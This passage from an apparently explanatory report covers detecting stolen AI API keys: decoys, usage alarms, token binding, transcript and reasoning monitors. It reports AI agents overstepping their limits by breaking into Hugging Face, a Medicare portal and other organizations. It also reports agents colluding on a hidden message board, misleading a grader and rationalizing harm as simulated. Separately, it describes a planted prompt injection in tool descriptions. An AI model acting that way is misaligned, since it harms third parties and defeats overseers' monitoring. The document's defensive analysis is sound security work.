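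| Takes one key and tries it | 1% | 3% |

The service would need as many decoys as real keys to catch the single-key thief half the time. A thief who wants a particular user's key would still avoid every decoy, because that thief doesn't pick keys at random. The agents in Amazon's investigation were closer to the top row, since they tested the keys they took.

These figures also depend on the thief being unable to tell a decoy from a real key. Each decoy therefore needs the right format and a plausible owner, and it should be stored among the real keys rather than in a separate table.

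The service also has to find out when a thief tries a decoy key. It sees the attempt directly if it issued the key, but if the decoy imitates a model provider's key, the attempt goes to the provider. In that case, the service needs a real key from that provider, on an account with no spending allowance, and the provider has to warn it promptly whenever someone tries the key.

A service that logs its reads can set a second alarm that goes off when someone reads a decoy key. In the middle row of the table, this would raise the chance of detection from 40% to 65%, and the warning would come before the thief tried any key. This alarm works only for logged reads, whereas an alarm on the use of a decoy still works if the thief copied the keys from the service's memory.

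When the alarm sounds, the operator knows that a thief has been in the place where the decoy was stored, but not which real keys were stolen. Putting different decoys in the database, the configuration files and the backups shows which of these the thief reached. It is safest to assume that every key stored in the same place as the decoy was stolen.

There is some evidence that agents fall for decoys. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (2026) reports 59 runs of ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. The agents touched a decoy in every run, and in most runs within five minutes. If the runs were independent, this is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. Tracebit sells decoys and designed the test, and the result depends on how many decoys it planted and how prominent they were. The result is also weak evidence of how agents would behave if their operators told them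 to expect decoys.

### Decoy AI servers

A decoy server that poses as a language model service can reveal much more about an AI agent than about an ordinary intruder. In an ordinary attack, the decoy receives only commands, and investigators have to guess their purpose. An agent may try to use the decoy for its own reasoning, and will then also send it the purpose of the commands.

This happens because a language model normally keeps no memory between requests. For each decision, the program that runs the agent has to send the model the information it needs, which usually includes the standing instructions, the goal, and a record of what the agent has done and found. An agent that uses a model on a stranger's server therefore sends all of this to the stranger. ARTEX is especially revealing because its planning agent works from a shared map of the assets and weaknesses found so far.

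Thieves who steal model access are the most likely to make this mistake, because such a decoy offers what they want. Cybernews reports that the agents Amazon caught had sent requests to decoys posing as popular model services.

The decoys belong to Amazon's MadPot network, which has tens of thousands of sensors and records nearly two billion interactions a day, according to Computertrends. The fastest contact from an attacker in 2026 came 87 seconds after Amazon switched a sensor on.

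The captured notes may show things that a victim's own logs can't, such as that the attacker was an AI agent, what its operator told it to do, and which other services it had attacked. Amazon used the notes to notify customers whose keys might have been stolen. A small service that holds keys could learn of a theft this way even if it had recorded nothing itself.

The notes are still an agent's account of its own work, and agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen. Decoy model servers also catch only agents that use them for inference, so they miss agents whose operators pay for a model or run one privately.

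Other decoys imitate the applications where people store keys. Sekoia, a security company, ran a fake server for Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and an intruder stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. In August 2026, an attacker tried to plant false tool descriptions on one of Amazon's decoys. The descriptions contained hidden instructions for any AI agent connecting to the server to send its credentials elsewhere. No agent loaded them, and Amazon thought the attacker was probably only testing the method.

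Decoys can also help signatures catch new exploits. Amazon searches its decoy records and network data for unfamiliar techniques and automatically turns them into signatures for its customers' detection services. If attackers try a new exploit on a decoy first, those customers may already have a signature for it when attackers use it on them.

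## Detecting a stolen key when it is used

If the service holding the key doesn't detect the theft, the next chance to detect it is when the thief tries the key. The issuer can see where each request came from, when it arrived, which model or function it called, how much work it required and often which program sent it. The owner usually sees only a usage page and a bill, but knows things the issuer doesn't, such as whether a new product launched that morning.

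| Change in how a key is used | Common innocent explanation | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from a new network address | The owner has moved to another cloud provider | Issuer, and the owner if the issuer shows addresses |
| Requests from two distant places at once | The owner's software runs in several data centers | Issuer, and the owner if the issuer shows addresses |
| A model or function the key has never used | The owner is trying something new | Both |
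| Requests at unusual hours | A scheduled job, or new customers abroad | Both |
| A jump in volume or spending | A successful launch, or a bug that repeats requests | Both, though the owner may see it late |
| One address using many owners' keys | A gateway that serves all those owners | Issuer only |

A few changes are harder to explain as legitimate use, such as a server program's key being used in a web browser. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes thieves who checked stolen Amazon keys with a script and then explored the accounts by hand in a browser. (LLMjacking is the security industry's name for running AI models on someone else's account.)

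Another good signal is AI services being turned on in the account of a customer who doesn't use AI. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until intruders used stolen keys to turn them on. An alarm on that change would go off before the first charge.

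### The test, the wait and the heavy use

Thieves often test a key at once but leave heavy use until later, which gives defenders some time. Wiz traced two companies' keys that thieves had taken from an AI developer platform. The breach was one of a series at such platforms in autumn 2026. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October alone.

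In both of Wiz's cases, the first unauthorized request came within 30 minutes of the thief accessing the credentials, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). It was a single request from a home internet address being used to test several organizations' keys at once. The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interpreted as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day, someone used it to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock in 30 hours. The second key turned up a week later in what looked like a resale pool, where one address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours.

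A limit on daily volume would have caught the first thief on the fourth day, when the rate of calls rose to more than 5,000 times that of the busiest of the quiet days. The issuer could have acted within the first half hour, because it could see that someone at one home IP address was trying keys from unrelated companies, while each company could see only one odd request. Wiz also found that the same version of the same program was used to examine both keys before the heavy use, so an issuer that finds one stolen key can search for others that the program was used on.

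The wait can last much longer than a week. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put decoy keys for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 Docker images, packaged copies of software that anyone can download. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that the OpenAI keys had small bursts of use and then several quiet weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied the account.

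The researchers suspect that thieves test keys and sell them, and that the keys sit idle until a buyer uses them. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* gives this some support. It describes access tokens stolen in May that other groups, as far as Wiz could tell, used weeks later. An owner who sees one strange request and then nothing for a month may therefore still be at risk.

It took 143 requests to empty the OpenAI account. Many small applications make that many in a day, so an alarm based on the number of requests would probably have missed the theft. But the requests contained more than 18 million tokens, the chunks of text by which providers bill, or about 126,000 per request. Counting tokens or money is therefore safer, though it will still miss a thief's initial test of the key. Google describes one group that deliberately kept its tests too small to set off victims' alerts. An alarm for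 a new address or an unfamiliar program can detect even a single small request.

### METR's stolen key

METR, two of whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, took weeks to notice that one of its keys had been stolen in March 2026. METR (2026) explains why.

One of its researchers was running agents on their own rented Amazon machine. The researcher meant to let people reach it from the internet only if they logged in through Google. But the application was "vibe-coded" (written largely by an AI at a person's request) and had a flaw that silently switched off the login check, so anyone could get in for several days.

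METR suspects that the attacker found the machine by looking through newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent on the machine for its API key and got it. They also added their own login key so that they could come back. METR doesn't say whether the attacker was a person or an agent.

Over three weeks, the attacker used the key for publicly available models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. That is an average of nearly $29,000 a day. METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

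- Its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens, and to streams of odd errors about rate limits, many of them spurious.
- Its internal usage dashboard did not show all users the data on requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a rate limit.
- The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived to set a natural ceiling, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on keys like this one.

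The first reason matters most for other organizations, because a heavy user's normal usage is high and uneven. Suppose an organization normally uses $100,000 worth of tokens a day and a thief adds $29,000. The total rises by 29%, an increase that one more experiment could also cause. If the stolen key belonged to a single project that normally used $500 a day, that project's usage would rise to 59 times its normal level. Giving each project its own key and monitoring each key separately therefore makes the same theft far more obvious.

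METR eventually recognized that the increase was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. It has since added spending alerts where it can, and it now monitors its keys for unusual use. It has also worked to remove "noise" alerts. This is as important as adding new alerts when staff have learned to ignore errors.

### How quickly the charges build up

An organization that pays for its usage will learn of the theft from the bill, but perhaps not for weeks. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that many providers set no limit on usage and bill at the end of a cycle. It has investigated cases in which attackers took exposed credentials and connected them within minutes to a "transfer station", a gray-market service that resells access to AI models. Charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and contained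 the misuse.

Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this kind of theft, and its Unit 42 team doesn't name the victims or give dates. Other companies report similar sums. Google describes a thief who supplied a resale service called Jet Night and made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an article from the login company Okta, also mentions a bill of nearly $1 million. Some of these accounts may describe the same incident, so they may not be separate evidence.

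Small customers can face a larger relative jump. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a Reddit post in which three developers in Mexico said that someone had misused their key for Google's Gemini models and run up $82,314 in charges in two days. They said they usually spent about $180 a month, so their daily spending was nearly 7,000 times the usual amount. One of the developers argued that Google should automatically halt or verify charges at such a level.

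There is a good case for an automatic stop, because an alert doesn't limit the loss until someone responds to it. At Jet Night's rate, charges grow by more than $2,000 a minute. An alert set at $1,000 should go out within the first half minute, but if the owner took an hour to respond, the charges for that hour would be about $125,000. A hard limit caps the loss at a known amount, but it also stops the owner's legitimate service, and a company whose customers depend on that service may reasonably prefer to risk a large bill.

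Spending limits don't help if the thief can change them. Unit 42 warns that attackers with a privileged account can remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts and logs. The owner therefore needs a warning whenever anyone changes a limit, and it should go to someone who can receive it without using that account.

### Why most alarms are false

Detecting stolen keys is harder for an issuer than for any one owner, because the issuer watches many keys and very few of them are stolen. Suppose an issuer has 100,000 keys in use, 20 of them stolen, and its detector flags 90% of stolen keys and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag 18 stolen keys and about 500 good ones, so only about 3.5% of its alarms would be correct.

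In general, if *s* is the share of keys that are stolen, *d* the chance of flagging a stolen key and *f* the chance of flagging a good one, the share of alarms that are right is

*sd* ÷ [*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

Because *s* is only 0.0002, even a small *f* means that most flagged keys have not been stolen. If the issuer revoked every flagged key automatically, it would cut off about 28 honest customers for each thief.

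The issuer can require a second signal before it acts. Suppose the first signal is a jump in spending and the second is use by an unfamiliar program, which occurs with 80% of stolen keys and 2% of good ones. If the signals are independent, about 14 of the 18 stolen keys and about 10 of the 500 good ones will show both, so 59% of the alarms will be correct.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Stolen keys caught, of 20 | Good keys flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
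|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 18 | 500 | 3.5% |
| Both signals | 14 | 10 | 59% |
| Either signal | 20 (19.6 on average) | 2,490 | 0.8% |

Requiring a second signal means the issuer misses about six stolen keys instead of two. At $100,000 or more per key, those extra four could cost more than the staff time needed to check hundreds of false alarms. A sensible compromise is to message the owner automatically after one signal, since the owner can often tell in a minute whether the use was theirs, and to suspend the key after two.

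This calculation assumes the two signals are independent, as did the earlier one for three alarms on one machine, but a single product launch can set off both. If half of the good keys flagged by the first signal also showed the second, the issuer would have 250 false alarms, and only about 5% of its alarms would be for stolen keys.

A warning from the service that stored the keys would raise the share of correct alarms much more than a better detector would. Suppose a breached service tells the issuer which 1,000 keys it held, and thieves are misusing 200 of them. The original detector, with one signal, would flag 180 of the misused keys and four of the others, so 98% of its alarms would be right. OpenCode, a coding tool whose console stored users' provider keys, contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after attackers broke into it on October 16, 2026, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode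 breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

### Searching public places for leaked keys

An issuer can also search public files for stolen or exposed keys and find some before anyone misuses them. This works best if the keys have a recognizable format, because a string of 40 random characters could be almost anything. An issuer can begin every key with the same few characters. If this prefix is eight letters and digits long, a random string has about one chance in 218 trillion of starting the same way, so nearly every match is a key or an imitation of one. The issuer can then check the match against its records.

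GitHub runs a program that searches public code for partners' keys. Amazon uses it for its cloud keys and, at Wiz's suggestion, added long-term Bedrock keys, according to Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*. When someone publishes such a key in a public repository, Amazon places the account behind it under a quarantine policy and emails the customer with the file where the key appeared.

The warning achieves little unless someone disables the key. In July 2025, GitGuardian found a key for xAI's models that a US government employee had published on GitHub. The repository disappeared after the employee received a warning, but the key still worked, according to TechRadar's *DOGE employee leaks private xAI API key from sensitive database*. GitGuardian could only notify people, since it hadn't issued the key.

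Quarantine can fail too. In a 2024 experiment, the security company Permiso published an Amazon key on GitHub. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that Amazon warned Permiso the same day, June 25, but didn't apply the quarantine policy until August 1. Heavy use began around August 4, about 40 days after the leak, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days, so the quarantine evidently didn't prevent it. Amazon objected that the experiment deliberately ignored good security practice. That is true, but automatic protection matters most for owners who ignore good practice.

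Thieves search for the same formats, often faster. In the first round of the Stony Brook study, they used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute of publication and all of them within 15 minutes. The fastest use came 7.86 seconds after publication. A scan that revoked keys within an hour would not have stopped those first requests, but would have prevented the spending on the OpenAI keys, which came weeks later.

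Scanners also have to search deleted copies of projects and individual developers' repositories. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that Wiz found working secrets from 65% of the 50 AI companies it examined, and many of the secrets were in those places.

A bigger weakness of leak scanning is that many stolen keys never appear in public, since a thief who copies keys from a service's database has no reason to publish them. Kirk describes 7 gigabytes of data, including dozens of valid API keys, that malware had taken from 5,871 infected computers. The data appeared on a Telegram channel in August 2026, where an issuer might have found it, but the malware's operators could already have been using the keys for some time. Leak scanning is therefore useful for catching keys that owners carelessly expose, but it does almost nothing against an agent that takes keys through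 a new exploit.

### Keys that don't work for a thief

Detection is much easier if a stolen key fails when the thief uses it. The simplest way to do this is for the issuer to accept a key only from listed network addresses, which both Kirk and Unit 42 recommend. A thief who tries the key from elsewhere gets an error, and the issuer sees a correct key used from a forbidden address, which is close to the alarm a decoy key gives. Sometimes the cause will be an employee who forgot to update the list, but the owner can check that quickly. The issuer has to report these refusals to the owner for the warning to be useful.

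Address lists suit a gateway that always sends its requests from the same machines. They protect its users if a thief copies the keys and uses them from another machine, but not if the thief controls the gateway and sends requests through it, because those requests come from a permitted address.

Limits on what a key can do can also deter thieves. In the Stony Brook study, no one used any of the restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys to run a model. But the second of the two keys that Wiz traced also had restrictions, and more than a million of the thief's calls succeeded. Whether restrictions deter thieves evidently depends on their details, and a key that can still run expensive models is worth stealing.

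Short lifetimes also make stolen credentials less valuable. If a thief copies a one-hour access token at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. A first test within half an hour, as in Wiz's cases, would often succeed, but the heavy use four or seven days later would fail, and the thief couldn't resell the token after a month.

However, the owner's software needs another credential to get a new token every hour. If the thief can also steal that credential, or can return to the machine as METR's attacker could, the short lifetime offers little protection. A short-lived token may also be as easy to misuse as any other until it expires. Wiz notes that programs present Amazon's short-term Bedrock keys in the same way as the long-term ones.

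A stronger protection is to bind the token to one client, so that a copy alone is useless. Two extensions of the OAuth standard describe how. In the first, RFC 8705 (2020), the client connects with a certificate, and the issuer checks that the token was made for that certificate. In the second, RFC 9449 (2023), the client signs each request. It creates a private key *s*, which it keeps, and a matching public key *p*. The issuer stores a fingerprint H(*p*) with the token. For each request, the client sends the token, *p* and a signature made with *s* that covers the address it is contacting and the time. The issuer accepts the request only if

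- the signature is valid for *p*, and
- the fingerprint of *p* equals the H(*p*) stored with the token.

A thief with only the token can't produce the signature. If they make their own key pair, the signature will be valid but the fingerprint won't match. Either way the request fails, and the issuer learns that someone has a token without its key.

For a holding service, the benefit depends on where it keeps *s*, just as the safety of encrypted keys depends on where it keeps the encryption key. The service can prevent copying by keeping *s* in a hardware module that signs requests but never releases *s*. A thief who can run commands on the server could still use the module to sign requests, but only until the service cuts off their access.

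### What misuse can't reveal

No detector can flag a key that a thief hasn't used, and light use may be hard to distinguish from the owner's traffic. If the thief of Wiz's first key had never made more than 120 calls a day, the total for a company making 100,000 calls a day would have risen by about 0.1%. A thief with access to the owner's machine is even harder to spot. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a laboratory test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace used stolen Claude credentials to take over a coding agent and make it send out data. All of the traffic went to the address the agent normally used. Darktrace recommends watching for changes in what the agent does and in how much data it sends and receives. The company had not seen criminals use the technique.

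An owner who notices misuse knows that someone else has the key, but not where the thief got it. The owner may have given the same key to three services and left a fourth copy on a laptop. OpenCode's users saw unauthorized charges of hundreds of dollars, and some of more than $1,000, but by October 20 the company had not disclosed how the attackers got in. Giving each service a different key at least lets the owner tell which service's key the thief is using.

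Issuers can narrow down the source of a theft by comparing victims, much as banks look for a shop that many defrauded cardholders have used. Suppose 2% of an issuer's customers use a particular gateway, which the issuer can recognize from the address of their normal requests. If thieves had picked five victims independently of where those victims stored their keys, the chance that all five used that gateway would be 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If all five did use it, the issuer would have good reason to warn the gateway's operator. Northflank, another hosting platform, asked its customers to replace their credentials after it received such a warning from Wiz.

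Identifying the flaw that exposed a key requires records from the service that stored it. Attackers who broke into the hosting platform Railway on October 20, 2026 ran up an estimated $740,000 on its customers' AI keys, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Railway's investigation found that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in its build system to read files and take a credential. Further configuration mistakes then let them reach a credential that could decrypt customers' stored settings. Database logs showed that they had picked out settings whose names matched AI providers' keys.

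The Railway theft is an exception to the pattern of thieves relying on old flaws and exposed keys, because the attacker used a new exploit to reach users' working keys. It is less clear whether an AI agent found the flaw. Railway says the attacker used AI models with their safety restrictions removed, but it has not published its evidence, and the attacker could have used the models for something other than finding the flaw.

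## Detecting theft from the agent's side

Railway's database logs showed which secrets the attackers selected, but not what any AI agent contributed to the theft. The organization running an agent can usually see this directly, because it can record the agent's commands and their results, the agent's outgoing connections and, with many models, the reasoning the agent writes between steps.

An agent's records can show what it intends, which a victim can only guess. When OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens on Hugging Face, the site received requests with valid tokens. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent wrote at the time that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope".

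### Searching transcripts for keys

The simplest check is to search transcripts for strings formatted like API keys, because a key an agent reads will normally appear there. If the operator keeps a list of the keys it gave the agent, any other key in the transcript is one the agent came across or took.

An agent can come across keys without stealing them, because it also reads documentation with example keys and public code with real ones. The operator could log an unfamiliar key when it first appears in something the agent reads, and raise a serious alarm if the agent later puts the same key in a command, request or message.

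Detection from the agent's side could have given OpenAI an early warning. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent had found the 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens and shared them by 09:41 UTC on July 10. Hugging Face's server first disclosed its own secrets at 04:38 the next day, almost 19 hours later.

Searching text takes little compute, but a transcript that contains working keys is a target for theft. The operator can replace each key in the transcript with a keyed hash, which lets investigators see whether the same key appears again. They may need the original key to tell the issuer which one to revoke, so the operator should keep an encrypted copy that few people can open.

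### Recording connections outside the agent's reach

A transcript shows the command that started a program, but may not show everything the program did afterward. A network log can show which addresses the program contacted. The operator has to keep the log on a machine the agent can't control. One of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox, and an agent with that control could alter any log stored there.

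A test that should have no internet access is easy to check, because any outside connection is a fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models broke into three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. One model scanned about 9,000 outside targets. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

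OpenAI had a harder problem, because its package server also contacted the internet for legitimate reasons. Many agents shared one login, so the server's log might not have shown which agent made a request. Separate logins would solve this, but OpenAI would have to manage tens of thousands of them.

The server's traffic still contained warning signs. OpenAI reports three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. The first successful connection was to the bug-tracking page on July 8, more than three days before any secrets leaked from Hugging Face's server. A package server rarely needs to connect to a bug tracker, so an alarm on unfamiliar destinations could have caught that connection.

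OpenAI is now limiting its research systems to approved destinations and adding firewalls that the agents' machines can't reconfigure. It is also adding tripwires, which work on the same principle as decoy keys. The restrictions hinder research tasks that need the live web.

### Having a second model review risky actions

The operator can also have a second model check an agent's actions before they happen. OpenAI offers this in Codex as "auto-review". When the agent requests an action that needs elevated permissions, the second model reviews the request. The system then blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it.

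After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of some of the agents' runs. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. One flag can be enough to expose an attack that takes several dangerous steps. As an invented example, suppose the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it misses all of five such actions is

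0.4⁵ ≈ 1%.

If the theft takes only one dangerous action, the reviewer misses it 40% of the time. Some steps may never reach the reviewer. For example, the agent found the 14 tokens by reading a public dataset, which doesn't normally need elevated permissions.

OpenAI's result is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be. The company tested its own product after the fact, on an attack it had already studied, and it doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when many agents are running. If 10,000 agents each take 100 actions and the reviewer wrongly stops 0.1% of those actions, someone has to deal with 1,000 interruptions. A programmer working with one agent would hardly notice that rate, but the staff running a large unattended test might start approving requests without reading them.

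OpenAI has a similar monitor for agents that work for long periods. According to IT Brief, it can pause a session and let the user decide whether the agent should continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved and reported that its revised safeguards caught far more of the bad actions. Leaving the decision to the user makes sense if the agent has strayed from the user's instructions, but it won't stop a user who wants the agent to steal keys.

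### Monitoring written reasoning

Many agents write out a plan before they act, so a monitor that reads their reasoning can sometimes raise an alarm before any damage occurs. The monitor is usually another language model. OpenAI's monitor checks both the agent's reasoning and its actions for signs of deception, data theft and attempts to get around security.

An agent's transcript can reveal an attack even if that agent refuses to take part. OpenAI quotes one agent that learned from the message board that other agents were running code on Hugging Face's machines, called this "clearly unethical" and declined to join. A monitor reading only that agent's transcript could have discovered the attack.

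OpenAI already monitored reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the intrusion. It claims its current monitors would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If the breach began when the server first disclosed secrets, the page would have gone out at least five hours before the time OpenAI's timeline gives for the 14 tokens.

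This claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this behavior in old transcripts. If the current monitors include those improvements, the incident is an easy test for them. OpenAI also reports that some agents tried to mislead the automated grader about their actions, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors check.

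An agent's reasoning can also be sincere but wrong. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package and wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems and sent back a security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's infrastructure. A monitor looking only for harmful intent might have accepted this explanation, but a network log would have shown that the internet was real.

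Reasoning monitors take more computing power than text searches because a second model must read much of the first one's output. They also limit how a developer can train its models, because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down without changing what it does. OpenAI tries to avoid such penalties, but it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models it later released, according to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*.

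An alarm also helps only if staff respond in time. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour. At Hugging Face, production secrets appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after they were first disclosed. This response would have been too slow if the exploit had set off the first alarm, but fast enough if the alarm had come a day earlier, when the agent found the exposed tokens. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if staff don't respond.

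### What a model provider can see

The company that supplies an agent's model can monitor for theft even when a thief runs the agent. Every customer's agent sends the company the kind of instructions and notes that the ARTEX agents sent to Amazon's decoys.

Providers already search this traffic for other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* lists classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models and other automated systems the company uses to find content that may break its rules. The page covers illegal and harmful content in general and doesn't mention stolen keys. OpenAI also says the hacking filters it uses for customers would have flagged its agents' responses in ExploitGym as unsafe.

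A provider could look for accounts whose agents read and test keys from many unrelated companies. Some of those accounts would belong to security firms that have permission to do this, so the provider would need to know its customers well. It would also have to inspect material that its customers consider confidential.

The account may also belong to a victim. The ARTEX agents ran on stolen keys, so suspending such an account would cut off the owner as well as the thief. But the provider could tell the owner that the key was stolen, and it might be able to identify other victims from its copy of the agent's requests.

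Providers can't see agents that run on someone else's model. The FBI found that ARTEX users most often chose Chinese models, so monitoring by American providers would miss much of that activity. A thief who downloads a model and runs it privately avoids provider monitoring altogether.

### OpenAI's alerts from May to July 2026

OpenAI received several warnings before it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Staff often understood the part of the problem they were looking at, but didn't see how it related to the rest.

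In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI doesn't say what the team concluded. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

Agents took administrator control of the package server on June 26. The next day, a security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI. The company gives no reason, but port sweeps are unsurprising in a hacking test, so this one may have seemed harmless.

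On July 5, after the server failed, another alert led responders to an unauthorized account and to add-ons that could run commands. They correctly concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the server, and they rebuilt it, which erased the message board as a side effect. Responders had fixed a security flaw without recognizing that the agents were cooperating to get around restrictions, and the agents had a new board three days later.

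Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI might have discovered its agents' involvement sooner by searching its network records for traffic to Hugging Face.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Staff connected it to ExploitGym but at the time saw nothing linking it to Hugging Face. The agents began reading the 956 secrets in OpenAI's secret manager at about 14:43, and responders started stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

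On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that it had already replaced two. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Both companies' records were needed to make the connection, because OpenAI held the credentials and Hugging Face knew that an attacker had taken them.

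Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticizes OpenAI's monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the tests. The criticism applies to the attack on Hugging Face, but better detection would not have been enough in June, because responders correctly identified the source of the alarm and still let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule makes pausing the default. If it had applied on June 27 and staff had classed the alert as severe, they would have had to pause the test because they knew the activity was real.

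### How long breaches went unnoticed

OpenAI took even longer to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. The agent was researching medical spending when it found a flaw in the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It used the flaw to read internal files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials or patient records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

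The table gives 2026 dates for that breach, the Hugging Face intrusion and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

| Breach | Entry | Operator found out | Victim told | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20, after 9 days | July 20 | An alert on OpenAI's own systems, then a comparison of credentials with Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12, within 55 days | September 10 | A review of past runs after the Hugging Face incident |
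| Anthropic's models at three organizations | April at the earliest | July 24, after 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | July 27 | A review of past runs after OpenAI's disclosure |

None of the operators in these cases had an alarm that recognized the break-in as it happened. Anthropic's records were good enough for it to find its incidents afterward. It started its review on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, and published them on July 30. Only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in.

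A person reading 100 transcripts a day would need almost four years to get through that many, so the search has to be largely automatic. If an automatic search wrongly selected 0.1% of the harmless runs and caught all six bad ones, staff would have about 147 transcripts to read, which a company could manage every week. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and at the same error rate each billion would produce a million false alarms. A company of that size needs either a far more accurate search or a focus on its riskiest tests.

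Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, automatically removed the package after about an hour.

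These delays cover only breaches that became public, and some incidents may never become public. OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior.

Operators can also lose time after they discover a breach. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12 but didn't email the Australian agency responsible until September 10. It had wanted to finish its investigation first, and later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Agency staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived.

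A delay like this could be expensive for stolen API keys. An operator that finds a stranger's key in a transcript should tell the issuer the same day. The issuer can revoke the key without knowing how the agent got it.

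## Establishing afterwards whether keys were taken

An issuer can revoke one suspicious key in seconds. Responding to an intruder is harder for a service that stores thousands of keys, because it has to decide which keys to replace and which users to warn, often without a clear record of what the intruder took.

An investigator can preserve the records on both sides, match their times, go through the five stages of a theft, and then reach a verdict. For each stage, the records may show that it happened, contradict it, or not cover it. The verdict on the whole theft is confirmed, probable, not excluded or excluded.

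### Preserving the records before they expire

The holding service should copy its request logs, its database and secret-manager logs, and the disks of the affected machines. It should ask each issuer to keep a record of every request made with the keys, including refused ones. If it knows who ran the agent, it should ask them for the agent's transcripts and network logs.

Repairs can destroy evidence. After a thief took its API key in March 2026, METR stopped the compromised machine, copied its disk, and copied the researcher's laptop before wiping the laptop. OpenAI's staff erased their agents' message board in July when they rebuilt the package server. Stopping a machine also clears its memory, so an investigator who needs keys or commands held there has to copy the memory first.

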